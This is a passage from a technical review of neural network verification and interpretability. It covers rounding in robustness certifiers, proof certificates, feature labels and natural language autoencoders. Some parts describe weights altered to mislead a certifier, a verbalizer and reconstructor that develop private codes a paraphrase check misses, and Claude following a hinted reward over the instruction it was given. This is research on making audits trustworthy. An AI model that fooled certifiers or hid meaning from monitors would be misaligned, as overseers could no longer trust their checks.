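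Verifying the verifier doesn't solve this. Murray (2026), in *Lipschitz-Based Robustness Certification Under Floating-Point Execution*, examined a robustness certifier that has a formal proof of correctness and computes in exact fractions. It still issued false certificates, because its proof assumes that the network computes exactly too. (Axon's reserved-register bug had a similar cause, a formal model that omitted a fact about the real machine.)

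Murray found false certificates for three normally trained image classifiers, but only for input changes of between 4 × 10⁻⁸ and 2 × 10⁻⁶, which are far too small to matter. At the usual sizes of 0.141 to 0.3, his search refuted no certificate for any test image. But when he altered the weights to mislead the certifier, he refuted 24, 204 and 370 certificates on the three models, up to 7.9 per cent of those issued, while each model lost less than two percentage points of accuracy.

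So rounding is a minor concern for developers who check their own 32-bit models, but a serious one for an auditor who receives weights from somebody with a reason to cheat. It also qualifies some earlier results, because they relied on verifiers that Murray lists as assuming real arithmetic both in the network and in their own calculations. Ladner and Althoff used one of these, CORA, to bound surrogates, and Hadad and colleagues used another, α,β-CROWN, on circuits.

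### Leaving room for rounding

One remedy is for the verifier to round its bounds outward, as Hara and Watanabe's extractor does. The bounds then account for rounding errors in the verifier's own calculation, but not for a network that adds in a different order. Every step of the second sum above is exact, so outward rounding returns the interval from 1 to 1, but a network that uses the first order outputs 0.

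Szász and colleagues prove that interval bounds cover the deployed result if the verifier follows the deployed network's order of operations, precision and rounding rules. This requires a deterministic system whose details are known. If the order can vary, the verifier has to find an order that gives the lowest or highest result, which they suspect is computationally hard in general.

It is easier to use a looser bound that holds for every order. For a dot product of n terms wᵢzᵢ, the rounding error is at most about

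n · u · Σ|wᵢzᵢ|

where u is 2⁻²⁴ in 32-bit arithmetic. (The bound assumes that no number becomes too large for the format, and very small numbers need an extra term.) For the three-number sum it allows an error of about 6, although the actual error is 1.

Murray carries such bounds through a whole network. Let m(x) be the exact margin on input x and m̂(x) the margin that the running network computes. Let L be a Lipschitz constant for the exact margin, and let x′ be any input within a distance ε of x. If rounding can change the margin by at most E at x and by at most E′ at x′, then

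m̂(x′) ≥ m(x′) − E′ ≥ m(x) − Lε − E′ ≥ m̂(x) − E − Lε − E′

The decision is safe if the last expression is positive. The rounded network has no Lipschitz constant, because two inputs can be extremely close and still round to outputs a fixed distance apart. The argument therefore has to go through exact arithmetic.

The extra requirement makes little difference for most of Murray's 32-bit models. The last column uses measurements from a 64-bit run to tighten the rounding bounds.

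| Model | Certified, ignoring rounding | Certified, with rounding bounds | With measurements too |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST (digits) | 95.7% | 95.5% | 95.7% |
| Fashion MNIST (clothing) | 83.7% | 82.2% | 83.0% |
| CIFAR-10 (photographs) | 46.1% | 18.9% | 33.0% |
| HIGGS (particle physics) | 82.9% | 76.8% | 81.6% |
| EMNIST (62 kinds of character) | 86.2% | 85.0% | 85.7% |
| EMNIST (47 kinds of character) | 77.8% | 74.1% | 76.2% |

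CIFAR-10 does badly because rounding error grows with the size of the numbers, and its inputs are large compared with the change being certified. The 62-character network has the same architecture and loses only about one percentage point.

Murray's certifier certified nothing in 16-bit arithmetic. It rejects any network with a layer where n · u, the number of terms summed times the unit rounding error, is 1 or more, because its bounds are useless there. GPT-2's MLP layers sum over 3,072 neurons, which gives 3,072 × 2⁻¹¹ = 1.5. This is an obstacle because language models usually run in 16-bit or smaller formats. Many chips multiply 16-bit numbers but add the products in 32 bits, which should allow much better bounds, but Murray leaves that case to future work. His theory has machine-checked proofs, but the 2,000 lines of Python that implement it do not, and he ran the networks on a single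 processor thread rather than a graphics chip.

Somani's robustness result allows for some rounding error, since errors in 32-bit arithmetic would normally be thousands of times smaller than his radius of 0.01515. The result does not cover errors in the last step, which computes the logits.

### Making the verifier show its work

Verifiers are large programs and have bugs. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) describes the field's annual contest, in which a tool gains 10 points for a correct answer and loses 150 for a wrong one. The organisers generally don't know the right answers in advance. When tools disagree, the one that reports a violation has to supply a working counterexample, so a false "proved" goes unnoticed unless another tool finds a counterexample.

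Rounding complicates even this test. Earlier contests accepted counterexamples that broke the constraints slightly, so one tool could prove a property, another could refute it, and both could count as correct. Under the 2026 rules, a counterexample's input must satisfy its constraints exactly, and the organisers compute the output in a fixed software environment. If the output misses its condition by at most 0.0001, the tool still gets full points, but its answer no longer counts against a tool that proved the property, so both tools can still earn points.

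A better solution is for the verifier to supply a proof that a simpler program can check. Marabou, a verifier that combines case splitting with linear arithmetic, can do this. Isac, Refaeli and colleagues (2025), in *Proof Minimization in Neural Network Verification*, explain the format with a toy network whose output is

y = f₂ + 2f₃

where f₂ and f₃ are ReLU outputs and so never negative. To prove that y is always above −1, the verifier assumes y ≤ −1 and looks for a contradiction. The equation requires f₂ + 2f₃ − y to be 0, but under the assumption it is at least 0 + 0 + 1 = 1. The certificate is a list of multipliers, one per equation, here 1 for this equation and 0 for all the others. The checker multiplies, adds, and confirms that the total cannot be zero. For any contradictory set of linear constraints of this form, such a list exists.

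A ReLU is not linear, so the verifier may have to treat positive and negative inputs to it as separate cases. The full proof is a tree of these cases, with a list of multipliers at the end of each branch. The checker confirms that the cases cover all possibilities and then checks every list. *Abstraction-Based Proof Production in Formal Verification of Neural Networks* (2025) notes that the number of case splits, and therefore the size of the proof, can grow exponentially with the number of neurons.

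Isac and colleagues shrink the proofs by deleting intermediate results that the final contradiction doesn't use. Their best method cut proof size by 37 to 82 per cent and checking time by 30 to 88 per cent, depending on the benchmark, but added 7 to 20 per cent to the verifier's running time. Checking can still be the bottleneck. *Efficient Certified Reasoning for Binarized Neural Networks* (2025) studies networks whose values are restricted to two options. An existing solver settled 123 of 125 problems, but its checker confirmed only 67 of the proofs within the time limit. A specialised solver and checker certified 124 of the 125.

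The checker is also part of the trusted base. Marabou's original checker was a C++ program that itself used floating point. Desmartin, Isac and colleagues rebuilt it in Imandra, a programming language with a built-in prover, and proved the mathematics behind it, including the fact about multipliers (*A Certified Proof Checker for Deep Neural Network Verification*, 2024). The new checker uses exact arithmetic, which makes it slower. If rounding has caused an error in the verifier's proof, the check fails and the user gets a warning. *Neural Network Verification with Proof Production* (2022) points out that a failed check may mean only that the proof is flawed and the property is still true.

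*Proof-Carrying Neuro-Symbolic Code* (2025) calls direct verification of a mature verifier close to infeasible. Researchers have started by verifying parts of verifiers. In *Proving Termination and Correctness of the Partitioning Engine*, Davis, Sha and colleagues (2026) proved in Dafny that the algorithm the verifier VERAPAK uses to divide up its inputs is correct and always finishes. Since coding agents can now write tens of thousands of lines of proof, verifying whole verifiers may become feasible. However, a verified verifier or a checked certificate covers rounding in the deployed network only if the theorem includes it.

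### Export, and the life of a certificate

Most verifiers read an ONNX file that other software has exported from the trained model, and nobody proves that the export is correct. ONNX does not formally define what its operations mean. *Neural Network Verification is a Programming Language Challenge* quotes the ONNX description of convolution, a basic operation in image networks: it "consumes an input tensor and a filter, and computes the output". The software that runs the file may also merge layers to save time. Comparing the original and exported models on many inputs reduces the risk of a mismatch but does not remove it.

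The property to be proved must also be written in a file, and the standard format is VNN-LIB. Its first version had no precise grammar and could refer to only one network at a time, which made it awkward to state that a surrogate matches a model. Version 2.0, released in 2026, has a formal grammar and can refer to several networks. Every benchmark in that year's main track had a version in the new format.

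A hash, the cryptographic fingerprint of a file, shows whether the network on disk is the one in the proof. Hara and Watanabe use hashes to link each saved circuit to its formula and to the earlier circuits it depends on. Vehicle, a system by Daggitt, Kokke and colleagues (2024), stores the network's hash with the verifier's result. When the proof assistant Agda relies on that result, Vehicle compares hashes instead of running the verifier again, and the proof fails if someone has retrained the network. Agda still accepts the result itself from Vehicle without checking it. A matching hash also identifies only the file. Szász and colleagues' networks changed their behaviour although their weights stayed the same, so a careful certificate also has to record the number format, the hardware and the software versions.

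Fine-tuning changes the weights, and quantization stores them in fewer bits, so a certificate for the original network no longer applies after either one. The property may still hold, but somebody has to prove it again. This favours checks that are quick to repeat, such as Somani's, which took about a minute. Fine-tuning his whole model would also end the guarantee against new bypasses.

The margin condition for surrogates offers a shortcut for quantization. If quantization changes the logits little enough throughout the declared domain, every decision stays the same. Quantization can also make deployment easier to verify, because integer addition gives the same result in any order, provided no total exceeds the format's range. But integer arithmetic needs different verification methods from those for real numbers.

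### From vectors to the road

A network's inputs and outputs are vectors, but people care about cars, patients or pieces of text. Daggitt and colleagues use the term "embedding gap" for the lack of a practical way to connect proofs about the vectors with proofs about the things people care about. Their example is a car on a straight road 6 metres wide, with a changing crosswind and a sensor that measures the car's distance from the centre line. They want to prove that the car always stays on the road if the wind changes by at most 1 per time step and the sensor is never off by more than 0.25.

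A neural network takes the current reading r and the previous one s, and outputs a change in velocity, c. The property it needs is

|c + 2r − s| < 1.25 whenever r and s both lie between −3.25 and 3.25

To see why this is enough, let p be the car's previous position and q its current one. At the same velocity, the car would move by q − p again and reach 2q − p. The controller adds c, and the wind adds at most 1. Errors in the readings change the estimate of 2q − p by at most 2 × 0.25 + 0.25 = 0.75. The next position is therefore less than 1.25 + 0.75 + 1 = 3 metres from the centre, which is where the road ends.

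The network, however, never receives metres. Other code first converts each reading to a number between 0 and 1 by adding 4 and dividing by 8. For the converted readings x₀ and x₁, the same property is

2.75 < c + 16x₀ − 8x₁ < 5.25 whenever x₀ and x₁ both lie between 0.09375 and 0.90625

Few readers could tell from this line that it concerns staying on a road. If people write the two versions of the property by hand for two different tools, they rely on their judgement that the versions match. In Vehicle, they write the property once, in metres, together with the conversion. The compiler produces the version for Marabou and exports the one in metres to Agda, where a separate proof covers the car and the wind. Daggitt and colleagues have proved in Agda that the translation for the verifier is correct, but they haven't proved this for the export to Agda.

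The deployed car still has to use the same conversion. Suppose a later version of the software adds 5 and divides by 10. A car 3 metres from the centre then produces 0.8 instead of 0.875, and the network responds as if the car were 2.4 metres from the centre. The car may leave the road even though the network file, its hash and the proof about vectors are unchanged. A proof also cannot show that the sensor's error stays within 0.25 or that the wind stays within the assumed limits.

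The gap can also cause false alarms. If a program encodes "yes" and "no" as 0 and 1, verifiers often check the whole interval from 0 to 1, because checking the two values separately takes a lot of computation. The verifier may then report a violation at 0.97, which encodes neither answer.

For a language model, software converts text to tokens and often adds instructions before the user's text. Suppose a circuit provably matches the program that copies the first quotation mark it finds. If the first mark in the added instructions is a double one, both the circuit and the program will close the user's single-quoted string with a double mark. The proof still holds for the tokens the model received, but the user typed only some of them.

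## What is lost when a verified result is put into words?

A guarantee can hold from a network's internals to a formula or a program and still be lost when someone puts the result into a sentence and readers have to predict the output from that sentence alone. A computer can run a program and a solver can analyze it because the program has an exact definition, which an English sentence lacks. Readers of "the model closes a string with the kind of mark that opened it" have to decide for themselves what counts as a string and whether an apostrophe inside it matters.

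The risk of putting a result into words depends on what the words describe. A feature's name is a guess based on examples. A paraphrase of a formula starts from an exact text but may omit parts of it. A summary of a circuit also makes claims about which steps cause which others.

### How features get their names

A replacement network can have millions of features, so researchers usually use language models to label them. Software collects passages on which a feature is highly active, and a language model describes what they have in common. A language model then scores the label. *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers* (Heap, Lawson and colleagues, 2025) describes three scoring methods. In simulation, the model predicts from the label how active the feature will be on each token, and the score is the correlation between the predicted and real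 activity. In detection, which takes less compute, the model uses the label to pick out the passages that activate the feature. In fuzzing, the model is given the label and passages with some tokens marked, and predicts whether the marked tokens are the ones that activate the feature.

Another approach is to generate new text from the label. *Disentangling MLP Neuron Weights in Vocabulary Space* (2026) tells a language model to write 40 sentences that should activate a neuron, using literal examples of its label, and 40 neutral sentences that should not, all unrelated to the label. This makes the test easy to pass. If a neuron fires on every number and its label is "years", the label could pass because the neutral sentences are unlikely to include a price or a house number.

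### Good scores, poor predictions

Huang, Geiger and colleagues (2023) ran an early test of such labels in *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons*, using descriptions that GPT-4 had written for neurons in GPT-2 XL. They sampled 300 neurons from the best-scoring 0.6 per cent, all with simulation scores of at least 0.8. For each label, GPT-3.5 listed 20 words or phrases that fit it and put them into sentences. The researchers also searched a large corpus for text on which the neuron fired and had GPT-3.5 judge whether that text fit the label.

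The neurons fired in 64 per cent of the cases where their labels predicted they would, and the labels covered only 50 per cent of the cases in which the neurons fired. The labels' original scores did not help identify which labels would do well, as their correlation with the new measure was −0.1. One neuron labelled "days of the week" responded to a mention of Wednesday but not to one of Thursday, and it also fired in a sentence about the Declaration of Independence.

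The original score used ten passages per neuron, five with the strongest activity and five chosen at random. Suppose a neuron fires only on "2000" and its label is "the years 2000 and 2001". Five random passages will almost never contain "2001", so the label can get a perfect score although half of it is wrong. Huang and colleagues found such mistakes by generating examples of everything the label covers.

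They also tested whether the model uses the neurons as the labels suggest. For the prompt "The year after 2023 is", they replaced a neuron's value with its value on "The year after 2000 is". If the neuron carries the year, the model should answer 2001. On most tasks, swapping the neurons with the best-scoring labels for a concept changed the answers about as often as swapping random neurons. Swapping neurons whose activity tracked the concept in the test prompts changed the answers much more often. A single neuron was not enough in any task, so the weak results may be due as much to the choice of neurons as the unit as to the labels.

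Vague wording is a separate problem. More than 30 per cent of GPT-4's descriptions contained "related to", as in "mentions of pizza and related food items", which may or may not include pasta. To test a label, Huang and colleagues had to replace it with a finite list of strings, and they left out ambiguous sentences. Their error rates therefore apply to a more precise version of each label than the one people read. They suggest that a programming language may be a better medium for the descriptions.

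### Labels for a network that has learned nothing

A label can also be accurate without showing anything about what a model has learned. Heap and colleagues trained sparse autoencoders on Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters, and on copies with random weights. They labelled and scored 100 features from each autoencoder. The scores for the trained and random models were similar, especially for the larger models. Scores fell to near chance only in a control where every token received a new random vector each time it appeared.

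A network with random weights still gives a word similar vectors each time the word occurs. An autoencoder can therefore find a feature for "trainers" or "small", and a correct label for it is easy to write. The standard scores did not show a difference that Heap and colleagues found by measuring how many different tokens activate each feature. Features in the later layers of trained models were less tied to single tokens, while those in random models stayed tied to one or a few.

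Some labels were also plainly wrong. One feature of a randomised model fired on "Stark" in "Starkville", "Stark Raving Solutions" and "Tony Stark", but the labelling model described it as nouns for people or entities with authority over something.

Any labelling study could run the same pipeline on a randomised copy as a control, which takes little extra work. Even with that control, a score covers only text like the sample, and its value depends on how competent the judging model is. A label may also stop being relevant when somebody rewords the prompt, because other features can become active, as Ladner and Althoff found.

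### Describing a whole activation

A natural language autoencoder describes an entire residual-stream vector in a few short paragraphs instead of naming features one by one. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, build one from two copies of the model under study. The first copy, the verbalizer, receives a vector h in place of a word and writes a text z. The second, the reconstructor, reads only the text and produces a vector R(z). Training rewards both for making

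‖h − R(z)‖²

small. This skips the surrogate, the circuit and the program, and leaves one link from the network to the words. The reconstructor serves as the check on that link.

The usual score is the share of the variation in h that R(z) recovers. It is 0 if the reconstructor always returns the average vector and 1 if it makes no errors. Anthropic's versions for three Claude models scored between 0.6 and 0.8. The training objective doesn't require the text to be true, or even to be English. The researchers therefore first train both copies on Claude-written summaries of the input, and they penalise the verbalizer for drifting from their style.

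Reordering the verbalizer's texts, paraphrasing them or translating them into French lowered the score only a little, so not much information was hidden in odd phrasing. Training improved results on five tests of whether the texts reveal facts about the input or predict the model's behaviour, although on one of them only from 83 to 86 per cent. However, a language model that saw the original input would probably do well on all five. According to *Verbalizing Activation Differences with Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), whether verbalizers reveal anything beyond their input is still debated.

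In another check, researchers edited a text about a half-finished couplet, replacing a rabbit with a mouse, and reconstructed a vector from each version. Adding the difference between these two vectors to the model's own vector changed the rhyme about half the time.

Many individual claims in the texts are false. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues recommend reading the texts for themes and giving more weight to claims that recur across neighbouring tokens. But they could check only claims about the input, because a claim about what the model is thinking has no original text to compare it with.

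Šekrst and Geld (2026) argue in *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* that successful reconstruction shows only that a text contains enough information to identify a vector, not that it describes the vector correctly. Similarly, a library shelf mark leads to exactly one book without describing its contents.

*How robust are natural language autoencoders* reports an experiment that supports this. The researchers trained two autoencoders on Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model. One started from ordinary summaries by Claude and the other from summaries that Claude had deliberately made false. Claude then judged the claims in the texts that both autoencoders wrote for 1,000 new passages.

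| Starting summaries | Stage | Variation recovered | Claims judged plausible |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | Before joint training | 0.61 | 21% |
| Ordinary | After | 0.70 | 7.6% |
| False | Before joint training | 0.33 | 0.08% |
| False | After | 0.68 | 0.7% |

The score can't be used to rank autoencoders by truthfulness. The second autoencoder got almost the same score, although more than 99 per cent of its claims were implausible. Joint training also made the first one less truthful while its score rose. Anthropic's autoencoder for Claude Opus 4.6 recovered less of the variation (0.61), yet its claims were plausible 64 per cent of the time for themes, 28 per cent for named entities and 24 per cent for details.

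One likely reason is that the false summaries still quoted the passage's last word correctly, and that word matters a great deal for reconstruction. An autoencoder that began with only the final paragraph of each summary, which covers the last word, reached 0.67.

*Train the Model, Not the Reader* (Dingeto, 2026) tested 1,517 specific claims from a published autoencoder for the same model by replacing each with a false alternative and measuring how much the reconstruction worsened. Only about 2 per cent of the claims made a noticeable difference. This is a lower bound because the test is not very sensitive. In a control, it detected a topic known to be in the vector only 28 per cent of the time. Masking the content words ruined the reconstruction, while paraphrasing did not, so the reconstruction score seems to depend more on the gist of a text than on its specific facts.

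Dingeto also trained autoencoders on artificial stories whose contents he knew exactly. In all five ordinary runs, the verbalizer and reconstructor developed private codes, meaning false wording that the reconstructor relied on. For example, the verbalizer might write "lamp" whenever the story contained a key, and the reconstructor would interpret "lamp" as "key". Paraphrasing the text could easily miss such a code, because the paraphrase would still mention a lamp. A separately trained reconstructor revealed the codes. With it, the share of coded claims that affected the reconstruction fell from 53–89 per cent to 8–23 per cent, while true claims kept their effect.

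This is translation validation with a validator trained alongside the translator, which makes the check much less useful. An independent reader is better. *Faithful Activation Verbalization* (Zhao, He and colleagues, 2026) turns a vector back into source text and has a separate, frozen model answer questions from that text alone. The method improved on the strongest alternative by up to 17.1 percentage points for the gist and 9.3 for details. These results are evidence that the text preserves information about the input, but they don't show how the network uses that information.

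Dingeto's remedy is to retrain the model under study so that a simple linear probe can read chosen facts from its vectors. On a model with 160 million parameters, the probe ranked a true claim above a false one 96 per cent of the time, compared with 82 per cent without retraining. The probe was almost as reliable when an adversary edited the texts to make false claims and still get a high reconstruction score. However, someone has to choose the facts before training, and the verbalizer stated them correctly less than half the time. As with Somani's program heads, the result applies to an altered model.

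### A proved formula can still mislead

When the artifact is a formula, its truth may be settled, and the danger lies in how people read it. One of the rules that Hara and Watanabe extracted and proved is

∃z [adj(x, z) and red(z)]

which one would naturally read as "an edge leads from x to a red vertex". Inside the proof, `adj` and `red` are only names for two tables of zeros and ones. If a later version of the software fills the first table with the edges reversed, the proof still holds but the sentence is false, because the rule now concerns edges that lead from a red vertex to x.

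A paraphrase can also drop a condition. The formula for reachability within six edges requires x and y to be different. "A path of at most six edges leads from x to y" sounds like the same rule, but in a triangle with edges from a to b, b to c and c to a, the sentence is true when x and y are both a, while the formula is false. For the two networks that failed on all-red graphs, the condition that some vertex is not red was the only sign of the error. A summariser who dropped that condition as clutter would produce a description that no longer showed the network's error.

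A shortened formula may be true only on the declared domain. The six-edge formula had 14,809 characters with all its components written out, and simplifications that rely on facts about the domain reduced it to 732. Someone given the short formula without the domain may apply it to inputs for which nobody has proved it.

The full formula, however, can be too long to read. All ten networks trained to recognise vertices next to a red one passed the proof, but their extracted formulas ranged from 34 to 355,428 characters, with a median of 3,292. The longest would fill nearly 180 pages at 2,000 characters a page. It was mostly repetition, with only 287 distinct parts among its 31,766. Automatic simplification turned all ten into the same 34-character formula without changing their meaning.

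That worked because a short equivalent existed. For more complicated rules, Hara and Watanabe save space by naming components. The standard six-edge formula has 113 characters, or 488 with the definitions of its components. A short formula is not necessarily easier to understand, and they say that human comprehension must still be evaluated separately.

### Summarising a circuit

A summary of a circuit needs evidence about the circuit's intermediate steps. Šekrst and Geld describe an experiment in which Anthropic researchers asked Claude 3.5 Haiku for the capital of the state containing Dallas. In an attribution graph, a "Texas" feature became active before the answer, "Austin". This suggests the summary "the model works out the state, then recalls its capital". When the researchers suppressed the Texas feature and inserted one for California, the model answered "Sacramento".

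This is good evidence for the intermediate step, partly because the researchers measured the effect in the original model rather than in its surrogate. The summary could still leave out a path that skips this step, such as a direct association between Dallas and Austin. The experiment might not reveal such a path, because a strong enough intervention on the state could override it.

Errors in labels accumulate in a summary, as errors do across the links of a chain. Suppose a summary describes five features, and predictions from each label that its feature will fire are right 64 per cent of the time, the rate in the GPT-2 XL study. If the errors are independent, all five predictions are right only about 11 per cent of the time (0.64⁵). Labels for sparse features may be more accurate, but a summary would still be less reliable than each label alone.

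An intervention can also change a model's answer without showing how to describe what was changed. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues gave Claude Opus 4.6 a prompt that asked for an odd number but hinted that even numbers earned a reward. Claude usually answered with an even number. They edited the verbalizer's text so that even numbers were "penalized" instead of "rewarded", and used the difference between the reconstructed vectors to steer the model, which then gave odd numbers more often. They interpret this as evidence of a latent belief about the reward. Šekrst and Geld point out that a representation of the instructions, or a disposition towards certain outputs, would respond in the same way. The experiment supports the claim that something at that position affects the answer, but not the claim that it is a belief.

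### Translating the sentence back

Formulas and programs allow a stricter check. One person or language model writes the sentence. Another, who has not seen the formula, turns the sentence back into a formula, given the declared domain and the definitions of the predicates. A checker then compares the two formulas over the whole domain.

This would catch the omissions above. "A path of at most six edges leads from x to y" would probably be translated back without the condition that x and y differ, and the checker could return the triangle as a counterexample. For the network with the hidden colour condition, a search through small graphs would find two red vertices joined by one edge, which would be enough to show that a sentence had left the condition out.

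A match proves that the two formulas agree, and so that at least one reader understood the sentence as intended, unless the second translator ignored a vague sentence and guessed the familiar rule. To test for guessing, one can change a condition in the sentence and see whether the resulting formula changes too. Other readers may still understand the sentence differently. Using several translators that were not trained together reduces the risk of a private code, and if their formulas disagree, the sentence is probably ambiguous.

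The check does not test readability, so a sentence that spelled out all 355,428 characters symbol by symbol would pass. It also does not work in the same form for features and activations, because they have no formula to compare with. Translating a feature's label back gives test sentences, and translating an activation's description back gives a vector, so in both cases the check gives a measurement on samples.

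### Testing readers

The most direct test of the last link is whether readers can use the explanation to predict what the network does. Language models can serve as inexpensive readers, as they already do in simulation scoring, but they may predict from general knowledge instead of the explanation. For example, a model that has learned Python can predict how a string closes without any information about the circuit. The test therefore needs a control in which the same reader gets no explanation, or one written for another network.

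The studies above also use human judgement, but mostly to check the automated graders. For example, two Anthropic researchers read 186 verbalizer texts and agreed with the grader 97 per cent of the time about whether each text expressed awareness of being tested. This supports the grader's labels, but it does not measure whether the texts help anyone predict the model.

A controlled study could randomly assign people to see the sentence, the formula, an explanation of a different network or no explanation, then ask everyone to predict outputs for the same inputs. The inputs should include cases where the explanation and common sense disagree, such as strings with several quotation marks or graphs in which every vertex is red. On ordinary strings, people without an explanation would score close to 100 per cent, leaving almost no room for improvement.

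Such a study would need about 290 independent answers per group to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting a rise in accuracy from 70 to 80 per cent at the usual 5 per cent significance level. Answers from the same person are not independent, so the real number would be higher. It would also help to give some people a deliberately false sentence about the same network. If they follow it as confidently as others follow the true one, a fluent explanation can mislead readers as easily as it can inform them.

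The study's result would be an average over the kinds of readers and inputs it included. A guarantee for a particular input still requires the formula and its declared domain, so both should accompany the sentence.
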